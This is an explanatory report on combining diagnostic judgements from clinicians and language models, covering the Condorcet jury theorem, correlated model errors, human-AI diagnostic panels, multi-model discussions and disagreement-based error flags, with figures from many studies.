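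The free-response science questions came from the same set as the multiple-choice ones, with the options removed. Given options, some model in a large group will usually pick the right one, even if only by guessing. Doctors don't get a list of options with each patient, so multiple-choice medical exams probably make a group of models look more capable than it would be in practice. The 12.7% figure is less certain than the others because a panel of five models marked the answers. It ranges from 3.8% under the most lenient marking rule to 24.1% under the strictest.

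Chen also found that routers gained almost nothing. He tested four of them on 15 models, using a mix of mostly easy questions. A perfect router would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points on this mix. The best router he tested gained half a point, which could have been chance. Another, a language model that read each question and a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model, so it gained nothing. Chen's explanation is that the wording of a question reveals little about which model will be right when strong models disagree. He did not train a router on the full set of 67.

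Majority voting was often less accurate than the best single model. Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, the majority was on average 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on the easy mix and 10 points less accurate on a harder set, because weaker models outvoted the stronger one. Voting also reduced accuracy in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

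Mixing models did help when they were about equally accurate. In Chen's comparison, three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than three attempts by the best one. A panel of correlated judges can also beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, but the panel outperformed every individual judge.

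The ceiling doesn't apply to a biopsy, which can find a cancer that the radiologist and every model missed.

### Giving more weight to better judges

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority makes the fewest errors when both answers are equally likely beforehand and the judges are independent and equally accurate. If their accuracy differs, a simple majority can be less accurate than the best judge alone. For example, if a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two radiologists who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, even if their errors are independent. The hospital would do better to use the model alone.

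Weighting the votes solves this problem. A vote for "cancer" from the model, which is right 90% of the time, multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A vote from a radiologist, who is right 70% of the time, multiplies them by 2.3. These factors multiply together when the votes are independent, so each vote's weight should be the logarithm of its factor. The model then outweighs two radiologists who disagree with it (a combined factor of 5.4), but not three (12.7). With four radiologists on the panel, the weighted vote is right 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for a simple majority and 90% for the model alone.

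Weighting votes by competence does little about shared errors. When Kohli weighted the nine models by accuracy, using the correct answers to set the weights, the panel's accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that a very large group is almost certain to be right even if the weights only roughly track competence, but this result assumes that the voters are independent. The weights would also have to reflect accuracy on deferred cases.

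### What discussion does to a vote

Discussion can make a panel less accurate even if every member is competent. In a standard model, each member copies an opinion leader with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) converts this copying into correlations between members' errors. Suppose a senior radiologist speaks first, and each of her four colleagues adopts her answer half the time and otherwise judges independently. Each of the five is right 70% of the time. The average correlation between their errors is 0.35, so the five are equivalent to about 2.1 independent radiologists. Their majority is right 73.0% of the time, compared with 83.7% if they had voted before she spoke.

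The model leaves out that the radiologists might learn from each other. If one of them finds a scan from five years ago showing the same nodule at the same size, telling the others will make them all more accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion usually improves individual judgement, though it can also spread misleading evidence or start a cascade in which people follow earlier speakers. If the five radiologists always agreed after discussion, their shared accuracy would have to rise from 70% to more than 83.7% to beat an independent vote. That is plausible when they have different information, but much less so when they have all read the same images.

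A hospital can get both independent answers and a group discussion by recording each radiologist's answer before they confer and again afterwards. This also shows whether radiologists changed their minds because of new evidence or because a senior colleague disagreed.

### How much agreement proves

When five independent radiologists, each right 70% of the time, all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. In the example where one scan in five is misleading, a unanimous panel is right only 88.6% of the time, which makes an error about eight times as likely. On the misleading scans alone, a unanimous panel is almost always wrong. Doctors can't tell from a unanimous vote which kind of scan they have.

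Kohli's nine models showed the same problem. They all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas equally accurate models with independent errors would have been right on more than 99.9%. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one model dissented.

Disagreement is normal in a good panel. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Five independent radiologists with 70% accuracy would be unanimous on only 17% of scans. If a real panel of similar accuracy is unanimous far more often, either many of its scans are easy or its members make the same mistakes.

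The size of the majority matters too. When the five independent radiologists split three to two, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one radiologist alone. When they split four to one, the majority is right 92.7% of the time.

### Five doctors and one patient record

Condorcet's theorem treats each vote as a separate piece of evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is wrong for courtrooms and many expert panels, because the members all interpret the same evidence. Suppose a triage note leaves out that a patient with a headache takes a blood thinner. Five physicians who read the note may all underestimate the risk of bleeding in the brain. A sixth would probably do the same, but a call to the patient's pharmacy would correct the mistake.

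The effective-number formula shows how much a different source of evidence can add. If the five physicians' errors have a correlation of 0.6, they count as 1.5 independent judges. Five more readers of the same note would raise this only to 1.6. One equally accurate physician with unrelated errors would raise it to 2.5, provided the hospital gave her estimate enough weight. A physician who examines the patient comes closer to that independence than one who only reads the note, although she may share the others' training. The actual correlations, including those between physicians and models, have to be measured in experiments.

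Even separate tests can share errors. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several doctors each run their own test for a virus on the same patient, but something in the patient's body could make all the tests unreliable. A second biopsy can also miss a tumour for the same reason as the first, such as a rib blocking the needle's path.

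## Experiments that pool clinicians' diagnoses of written cases

Much of the evidence on diagnostic panels comes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on written cases. A user writes up a patient from their own practice, with the history, examination and test results, and records the correct diagnosis. Other users read the case and independently enter one diagnosis or a ranked list, so researchers can later combine their answers into panels of different sizes.

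Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, pooled diagnoses of 1,572 cases from 2,069 users. About 59% of the users were residents or fellows (doctors still in training), 21% were fully trained attending physicians and 20% were medical students. For each case, the researchers drew ten answers at random, used one to measure individual accuracy and formed groups of two to nine from the rest.

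A points system combined the lists into one ranking. A diagnosis earned 1 point for being first on a list, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and its points from all the lists were added together. An individual or a group counted as right if one of its top three diagnoses matched an answer from the case's author. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, groups of two 75.0%, groups of five 80.3% and groups of nine 85.6%.

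Adding a second person raised accuracy by 12.5 points, because a list of three has room for both people's first choices. In a yes-or-no vote, a second judge would not improve accuracy, because two judges can only agree or tie. Some of the gain from pooling could come from longer lists, since a user who entered only one diagnosis had only one chance of being right. But when Barnett and colleagues counted only each user's first diagnosis and the group's top answer, groups of nine were still 19.7 points more accurate than individuals.

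Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than single specialists. On 166 cases, a specialist in the relevant field was right 66.3% of the time, while the pooled diagnoses of two non-specialists were right 77.7% of the time and those of nine were right 85.5%. A hospital that sends a heart case to one cardiologist might do better with two general physicians who answer separately. However, single non-specialists were right 63.9% of the time, almost as often as the specialists, so the cases may not have needed much specialist knowledge.

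### Adding language models to the panel

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues used the same platform to test panels that mix physicians and language models. They took 2,133 cases without images and 40,762 ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians, most of whom were residents or attending physicians. They gave the same cases to five models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

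To pool free-text answers, a computer has to treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same diagnosis. Zöller and colleagues matched every answer to SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives each concept one code for all its synonyms. Their software first standardised spelling, plurals and acronyms and looked for an exact match, which it found for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, it used a language model trained on medical texts to find the concept closest in meaning. When they tested this second method on the diagnoses that had an exact match, it gave the same concept 99.4% of the time.

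Zöller and colleagues used the same scoring rule as the earlier study but multiplied each source's points by a weight. Every source starts with a weight of 1. Whenever it gets a training case right, its weight grows by the share of the panel that got the case wrong. In a panel of one model and one physician, the model's weight grows by 0.5 when only the model solves a case and stays the same when both solve it. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many had answered only a few cases. They learned the weights on a fifth of the cases, tested them on the other four fifths, and repeated this with different splits.

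Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the pool of all five outperformed 85% of physicians. Even so, adding one physician improved every model and the five-model pool. The gain was smallest for the best model and largest for the worst. For a panel of physicians, adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another physician.

### Why a weaker physician improved a stronger model

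The physicians and the models missed different cases. The table shows how often each left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, and how often another source included it. The ranges cover the five models.

| Who missed the diagnosis | Share of all cases missed | Who else might have listed it | How often they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
| A model | 34–54% | Five physicians, pooled | 55–65% |
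| One physician | 49% | A model | 31–51% |
| Five physicians, pooled | 22% | A model | 17–32% |

Most models did better than a physician working alone, but groups of five physicians whose diagnoses were pooled missed fewer cases than the best model. When a single physician listed a diagnosis that a model had missed, the physician usually ranked it first.

Physicians and models still tended to miss the same cases. A physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed. These percentages imply that the best model and a typical physician missed the same 24% or so of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent.

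A physician and a model that were both wrong were also less likely to rank the same wrong diagnosis first than two models that were both wrong. SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so points for wrong diagnoses spread over many codes, while points for the correct diagnosis accumulate on one.

Suppose a patient has sudden breathlessness caused by a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. A model weighted 1.3 and two physicians weighted 1 each submit lists of diagnoses. One physician types "PE" and the other "pulmonary embolism", which the software counts as the same diagnosis.

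| Diagnosis | Model | Physician A | Physician B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 3rd: 0.43 | 1st: 1 | 2nd: 0.5 | 1.93 |
| Pneumonia | 1st: 1.3 | – | – | 1.3 |
| Heart attack | – | – | 1st: 1 | 1 |
| Heart failure | 2nd: 0.65 | – | – | 0.65 |
| Panic attack | – | 2nd: 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Asthma | 4th: 0.33 | – | – | 0.33 |
| Anaemia | 5th: 0.26 | – | – | 0.26 |

The pooled list puts the embolism first, although the model ranked it third and Physician B ranked it second. Adding only Physician A's list to the model's would also have put it first, with 1.43 points against 1.3 for pneumonia. If the model had left the embolism off its list, adding Physician A's list would have raised it only to second place, but adding both physicians' lists would still have put it first, with 1.5 points.

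A physician's mistakes do less harm in this system than they would if her answer replaced the model's. Her first choice gets 1 point and the model's gets 1.3, so she can't put a diagnosis first unless the model also listed it. If she is wrong, her suggestions mostly push out the model's fourth and fifth choices, which are the least likely to be right.

### Whether the result holds for newer models

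Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2024) had already reported the experiment in a June 2024 preprint, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, with the same five models, all released in 2023 or early 2024. No one appears to have published a repetition with models from 2025 or 2026. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most comparisons of physicians and AI predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

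A stronger model leaves less for a physician to add. The best model in the study missed the diagnosis in 34% of cases. A physician who lists the correct diagnosis in 30% of those can correct about 10% of all cases. If a newer model missed only 10%, the same physician could correct at most 3%. She might also list the correct diagnosis in a smaller share of the missed cases, because the cases a better model still misses are probably harder for her too.

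Recent comparisons suggest that individual physicians now have less to add to a model's diagnoses, but they don't test pooling. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the first diagnosis from a primary-care system called Doctorina was correct more often than that of each of eight physicians, by 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points, though each physician answered only about 30 cases. *RareLens* (2026) tested a model for rare diseases on the whole process of care. The model succeeded in 21.3% of cases, physicians who used it in 10.0% and unaided physicians in 0.8%. The physicians who used the model could reject its advice, whereas pooling would have kept its answers on the list. But physicians who succeed in fewer than 1% of cases alone could hardly have added much to that list.

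Panels may compare better with a model than single clinicians do. In *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, a 2026 study of written radiology reports on bones, joints and muscles, the model's first diagnosis was right more often than individual readers'. After the researchers combined the readers' answers, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though that doesn't prove the panel was as accurate as the model. Physicians' answers can also be given to a model instead of being counted as votes. According to HealthManagement.org's *human ai collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, models did better on a set of 35 cases when they received residents' pooled lists of diagnoses.

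### Calling a second human only after a disagreement

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a cheaper way to combine people and a model. One human and the model judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human decides. For a yes-or-no question with independent errors, let *h* be each human's accuracy and *m* the model's. The accuracy of the tree is

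*h* × *m* + *h*² × (1 − *m*) + *h* × *m* × (1 − *h*)

The first term covers cases where the first human and the model are both right, and the other two cover cases where they disagree and the second human is right. The average number of humans per case is

2 − [*h* × *m* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *m*)]

With radiologists who are right 70% of the time and a model that is right 85% of the time, the tree is right 84.7% of the time and needs an average of 1.36 radiologists per case. A majority vote of three radiologists, with the third called only to break a tie, is right 78.4% of the time and needs an average of 2.42. The tree uses 44% fewer human judgements than the vote, but it is no more accurate than the model alone.

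The tree overrules the model only when both humans disagree with it, so it improves accuracy only if two humans who agree are more reliable than the model. In this example, two independent radiologists who agree are right 84.5% of the time, just below the model's 85%. They would correct about half of the model's errors, but in 7.7% of all cases they would overrule the model when it was right, which cancels the gain.

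Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they applied the tree to six existing datasets: two on skin cancer images, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on fake videos and one on whether offenders would be arrested again. The tree beat a three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, with the largest gain on magnified skin images. It needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, and it also beat votes by 15 people. But the model alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset.

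A hospital might still accept slightly lower accuracy so that a person approves every decision. It can also adjust the model's cut-off to suit the harms involved. At one extreme, the model calls every lesion cancer, and both humans must judge a lesion harmless to overrule it. However, the tree can't catch a mistake that the first human and the model both make, because nobody else sees the case. With the accuracies above, this would happen in 4.5% of cases if their errors were independent, and more often if they weren't.

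None of the six datasets contains written cases with open-ended answers. Zöller and colleagues suggest using the tree for such cases, but a hospital would first have to define what counts as agreement between the physician and the model. In 46% to 51% of their cases, the two ranked the correct diagnosis differently or only one of them listed it. A hospital with a strict definition could therefore call in the second doctor about half the time. That doctor might also name a third diagnosis, leaving the disagreement unsettled.

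### Letting clinicians see one another's estimates

Pooling independent lists keeps doctors from copying one another, but also from learning from one another. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, tested a compromise with 2,941 clinicians. Each clinician used a mobile app to read one or two of seven written cases, estimate the patient's risk of a bad outcome, and choose a treatment. In each of 56 trials, the app put 40 clinicians into an anonymous network, twice showed each of them the average risk estimate of four others, and let them revise their answers each time. In 28 control trials, clinicians had the same chances to revise but saw nobody else's estimates.

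On a scale where 100% is a perfect estimate, average accuracy rose from 76.3% to 81.3% in the networks and from 76.8% to 79.3% in the control groups. The clinicians who were least accurate at the start improved most. In the bottom quarter, the share who chose the correct treatment rose from 23% to 35% in the networks and from 25% to 32% in the control groups, so most were still wrong at the end. The top quarter's estimates became about three points less accurate in both the networks and the control groups, which suggests that seeing other people's estimates did not cause the decline.

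The networks improved because accurate clinicians changed their estimates less than inaccurate ones, which drew the group towards the better estimates. Nobody could see who was senior, and everyone had the same number of contacts. But hospital doctors often turn to the same few senior clinicians, and Centola and colleagues warn that this can spread one person's mistake. A model's mistake could spread in a similar way if every member of the network saw its answer.

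An earlier experiment, *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021), tested whether these networks could reduce a bias that many clinicians share. Instead of reading a written case, each of 840 clinicians watched a video of either a white male actor or a Black female actor describing the same chest pain from the same script. The clinicians initially gave both patients similar risk estimates, but 22% recommended the guideline treatment for the man and 14% for the woman.

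In the networks, the share recommending the guideline treatment for the woman rose to 27%, and the final difference between the two patients was not statistically significant. The control groups did not improve significantly. With only seven trials in each condition, a smaller difference could have gone undetected. Although 27% is almost twice the initial share, a majority vote at the end would still not have chosen the guideline treatment.

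### What written cases leave out

The editors of the Human Diagnosis Project choose cases partly for their teaching value. Zöller and colleagues think this may exclude very difficult or rare cases and leave too few routine ones, so the gains they measured are probably an upper limit on what pooling would achieve in practice. Their study and the one by Barnett and colleagues measured only diagnoses, so neither shows whether a better list of diagnoses would have changed a patient's treatment.

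The cases are also complete. Before publishing a case, the editors check that it contains enough information to support the diagnosis. Doctors with a deferred patient often lack that information, and their best answer may be to order another test, but these experiments give no points for that. *Evaluation of a Health Information Technology–Enabled Collective Intelligence Platform to Improve Diagnosis* (Fontil, Khoong and colleagues, 2019) describes the design of a randomised trial that is closer to this situation. The trial uses real cases that clinicians in primary-care and urgent-care clinics are unsure about, and tests whether pooled opinions improve diagnostic confidence and accuracy.

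Neither pooling study selected cases because a model was uncertain about them, so the studies don't show how accurate a panel would be on cases a model defers. On those cases, a panel could also replace some of the model's correct answers with wrong ones.

The reference standard is also an opinion. Each case's author supplies the answer, and the editors approve it before anyone else responds. The panel therefore can't influence the answer, but the author may have made a mistake that the panel's members would also make. The scoring would then count their shared error as correct and penalize any physician or model that gave the right diagnosis.

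## Benchmark tests of second models and panels of models

A hospital could also send a deferred case to a panel of other models, whose answers cost far less than physicians' time. Researchers usually test these panels on exam questions or written cases with known answers. The panels follow four main designs.

The simplest method is repeated runs, in which software gives one model the same case several times and keeps the most common answer. The answers can differ because language models usually pick each word partly at random. In role-playing, one model receives the case under several sets of instructions, for example to answer as a cardiologist or to look for faults in a colleague's diagnosis, and a final run combines the replies. Microsoft built a panel of this kind for simulated work-ups. In a vote, models from several developers answer separately and software counts their answers. In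 a discussion, the models also read one another's answers and revise their own, usually until a supervising model ends the exchange and writes the final list.

Running one model repeatedly or having it play several roles can't supply a fact that the model never learned, but votes and discussions among different developers' models can if those models differ enough.

### One model in several roles

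In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) compared several ways of using a single model on 2,000 discharge notes from a Boston hospital. They hid the final diagnoses and gave the model a shuffled list of right and wrong ones to accept or reject. The table shows the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses right diagnoses or accepts wrong ones.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
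|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 78.7 | 75.8 | 81.1 |
| Ten lines of reasoning, most common answer | 78.9 | 76.4 | 81.0 |
| Identical agents, majority vote | 85.8 | 74.0 | 78.2 |
| Fixed specialist roles | 82.8 | 75.5 | 85.3 |
| A critic challenges the first answer | 83.1 | 75.6 | 85.6 |
| Specialist roles chosen for each case | 87.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 |

Taking the most common of ten answers barely changed the score, though with Llama it used about ten times as much text as a single run. Lu and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, which may explain why the extra answers added so little. Fixed roles and a critic helped two of the models but not the third. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, a diagnostic system was also no more accurate with a critic (87.1%) than without one (88.4%).

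The last row is Lu and colleagues' own system, CAMP. One run of the model acts as the attending physician. It reads the note, provisionally accepts or rejects each diagnosis, and writes instructions for three specialists suited to the case. For example, it might tell a neurologist to look closely at an artery that did not show up on the scan and at the patient's unsteady walk. Each specialist then votes keep, refuse or neutral on each diagnosis and quotes evidence from the note.

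If all the specialists who take a side agree, and they outnumber the neutral ones, their decision stands. If they agree but don't outnumber the neutral ones, the system treats the panel as lacking the right expertise and returns to the attending's provisional answer. This happens, for instance, when the panel includes an addiction specialist and the diagnosis is a narrowed neck artery. If some vote to keep a diagnosis and others to refuse it, the attending reads their arguments and decides. In one case, two specialists refused a diagnosis of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no abscess or general signs of inflammation. The third pointed to local redness and swelling, and the attending correctly sided with the third.

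CAMP's advantage was smaller with a stronger model: it scored 91.3 with GPT-5.4, compared with 90.0 for a single run. In a test on 200 notes, the score rose from 64.8 with one specialist to 69.0 with three, but panels of four to seven did no better. The main comparison tests the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the neutral votes contributed.

A panel that can flag cases outside its expertise would be valuable for deferral, but CAMP's fallback is another answer from the same model. A hospital could instead call a human specialist or order a test when most of the panel's votes are neutral.

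### How often different developers' models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated judges would probably match more often than chance. The effect can be stronger in law, where *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of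 the time.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression for the Helm leaderboard implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points on Helm, but about 7 on the other leaderboard. A hospital that pairs the two best models may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

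Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that the models are different. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

They also used models to mark other models' answers, which is similar to having a second model check a diagnosis. The marking models overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

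Models also tend to get the same medical questions right and wrong. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* tested 16 models on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams. The correlation between two models in which questions they got right ranged from 0.39 to 0.58. By the effective-number formula, 16 models this correlated are equivalent to only about two independent ones.

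A vote among such models improves little on the best single model. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 medical questions to 12 models from six developers. The majority was right 88.0% of the time and the best single model 88.3%, while the vote cost about ten times as much. The best group of four, picked after seeing the results, reached 89.4% at about three times the cost of the best model. The six smaller models together scored 85.1%, less than the best of them alone.

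All 12 models missed 107 questions (3.5%), so no vote among them could have got these right. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer, which was marked wrong but may in some cases have been right. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the 107 questions, and it judged 65 of the official answers to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician has settled these cases, and the auditing model could share the other models' mistakes.

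The models in these votes also had answer options to choose from. Without those options, the models' average accuracy on three of the four question sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

### A discussion among three companies' models

*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from different companies diagnose better together than copies of one model. The study used OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all released in 2025. Each single-vendor team had three copies of one model, and the mixed team had one of each.

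Another copy of o4-mini supervised every team. It presented the case, and the three members responded in a fixed order. Each member received the whole conversation so far and gave a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons. The supervisor commented on the lists and prompted the members to agree. It ended the discussion when the lists had settled, or after 13 turns at most, and wrote the final list.

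Yuan and colleagues used three sets of rare-disease cases from RareBench (MME, HMS and LIRICAL) and difficult case reports from medical journals, collected in DiagnosisArena. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of cases in which the right diagnosis came first. The second is the percentage in which it appeared anywhere on the list, which had five places for DiagnosisArena and ten for the RareBench sets. The "best" model or team for the first number may not be the best for the second.

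| Test set | Cases | Best single model | Best single-vendor team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 40 | 30.0 / 47.5 | 35.0 / 57.5 | 40.0 / 65.0 |
| HMS | 88 | 47.7 / 76.1 | 47.7 / 77.3 | 51.1 / 77.3 |
| LIRICAL | 370 | 36.2 / 54.0 | 33.8 / 52.6 | 35.7 / 57.2 |
| DiagnosisArena | 165 | 32.1 / 46.1 | 35.8 / 47.9 | 36.4 / 49.1 |

The mixed team did best or tied for best on every measure except one. On LIRICAL, the largest set, Gemini alone put the right diagnosis first slightly more often. Most of the mixed team's leads were small. On DiagnosisArena, for example, it put the right diagnosis first in 60 cases, and the team of three o4-minis did so in 59. The big gains were on MME, which has only 40 cases.

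Having a model discuss cases with copies of itself sometimes made it less accurate. Gemini alone listed the right diagnosis in 70.5% of the HMS cases, but a team of three Geminis listed it in 59.1%.

The mixed team also lost some diagnoses that a single model had found. On MME, Yuan and colleagues report that it recovered the diagnosis in 22.5% of cases that the strongest single model had missed, and lost none. Those figures fit a comparison with Claude, but Gemini's ten-item lists were better on this set, and the team's net gain over Gemini was 17.5 points. On the other sets, the team lost between 6.8% and 14.1% of cases but recovered more than it lost. Compared with the team of o4-minis on HMS, it recovered as many diagnoses as it lost.

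One of the lost cases was a patient with kidney damage, stretch marks and abnormal blood fats. Working alone, o4-mini correctly ranked focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters, first. In the mixed team, it initially ranked this diagnosis first again. Gemini then ranked it sixth and Claude left it out, because both ranked metabolic or hormonal explanations higher. On its next turn, o4-mini dropped the diagnosis too, and the final list didn't include it. A vote on independent lists would at least have recorded that one model disagreed.

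Discussion can also spread an unsupported finding, as happened in one recovered case. The patient had a small jaw, a high palate and what the opening message called an abnormal chest shape. Gemini suggested a rare syndrome that o4-mini had missed, and by the second round o4-mini correctly ranked it first. But Gemini then cited "multiple posterior rib gaps" as a finding in this patient. The opening message hadn't mentioned rib gaps, and the phrase resembles Gemini's own earlier description of the syndrome. Claude called the detail "game-changing" and became more certain. The unsupported finding favored the right diagnosis here, but models could agree on a wrong one in the same way.

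Yuan and colleagues checked two possible sources of bias. On MME, the mixed team still put the right diagnosis first most often when Gemini or Claude supervised. Because o4-mini had also graded the answers, they regraded the RareBench cases with software that matches disease names. The scores fell, but the mixed team still came first on that measure in all three sets. They did not compare the discussion with simply pooling the three models' separate lists, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the discussion and how much from using three different models.

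### What happens when every model reads the same evidence

Many medical AI systems look up reference material before they answer. This should fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but it also makes the members of a panel less independent if they all read the same material.

*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with 34 models and 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model first answered unaided. A separate system then searched a radiology reference collection and wrote a neutral report on each question and its options, and every model answered again using the same report.

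| Measure | Unaided | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Models that chose the most popular answer (median) | 85% | 97% |
| Models that were right (mean) | 74% | 81% |
| Questions on which the most popular answer was right | 153 | 149 |
| Best single model, questions right | 148 | 154 |

The report raised the models' average accuracy, and weak models gained most. Ministral-8B, a small model, rose from 54% to 76%. But the panel's most popular answer was right on four fewer questions with the report. The panel beat its best member by five questions without the report and trailed its best member by five with it. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show that improving a panel's members doesn't necessarily improve the panel.

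With the report, the models still agreed more when the most popular answer was right. The median share of models behind that answer was 97% when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. However, on 11 questions the report increased agreement on a wrong answer. The number of cases in which at least 80% of the models agreed but fewer than 40% were right rose from one to three. A hospital that gives its second model the same search results as its first should expect the two to agree more often, and should treat their agreement as weaker evidence that the answer is right.

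### Disagreement as an alarm

Even when a second model can't improve answers, it may show which ones need checking. Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026) presents a proposal by Farhad Abtahi and colleagues, who argue that disagreement between models may be more valuable than consensus. The proposal is conceptual, but other researchers have tested parts of it.

The check that needs the fewest resources compares one model's answers across repeated runs. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, tested it on seven models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Disagreement between runs detected arbitrary errors but missed errors that a model repeats with confidence, which they consider the most worrying clinically. They recommend using the check to decide which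 answers to examine first, never as proof that an answer is right.

A second model can catch some of those repeated errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that calculates how improbable the first model's answer is according to the second, and flags the most improbable answers. It needs no answer key, so a hospital could apply it to every case, though it is not specific to medicine.

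The results of *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) can be used to estimate how well disagreement between two models flags errors. Two small models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, extracted facts from 400 pathology reports on children. Both were right on 64.0% of the facts, both gave the same wrong answer on 14.0%, and they gave different wrong answers on 8.2%. Only one was right on the remaining 13.8%. If a hospital used one of these models and checked it with the other, disagreement would on average flag 52% of the first model's errors and 10% of its correct answers. When the two models agreed, they were wrong 18% of the time.

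A larger panel catches more errors but raises many more false alarms. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, all 12 models were right on 1,448 questions. A hospital that investigated every question on which the models disagreed would catch at least 71% of the majority's errors. It would also investigate about 1,260 questions that the majority got right, or 47% of the majority's correct answers. Any error it missed would be among the 107 questions that all 12 models got wrong, and more than half of those have doubtful answer keys.

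A model asked whether a colleague's result is correct may do little more than compare it with its own answer. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested this with calculations in medical physics, which covers matters such as radiation doses. It compared each model's false alarms with those of a simple rule that flags any result that differs from the model's own answer. For five of seven models, the two false-alarm rates were within 2.7 percentage points. If the models do work this way, a checker that gets a calculation wrong will tend to reject a colleague's correct result.

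Some checkers are also biased towards one verdict. A model can catch every error by flagging every clinical note, or avoid false alarms by flagging none. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) therefore tests 15 models on matched pairs of notes, one with an error and one without, and gives credit only when a model classifies both correctly. The same model could be biased towards "error" in one language and "no error" in another. A hospital should test a checker on both correct and faulty notes in the language the hospital uses.

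The value of an alarm also depends on how often the first model is wrong. The earlier lung-nodule model is 97% accurate on all scans and 60% accurate on deferred ones. If a second model caught its errors and raised false alarms at the rates from the pathology reports, a larger share of the alarms would be correct on deferred scans than on all scans.

| | All scans | Deferred scans |
|---|---|---|
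| First model wrong before the check | 3% | 40% |
| Alarms per 1,000 scans | 110 | 266 |
| Alarms that point to a real error | 14% | 78% |
| First model wrong although the second agrees | 1.6% | 26% |

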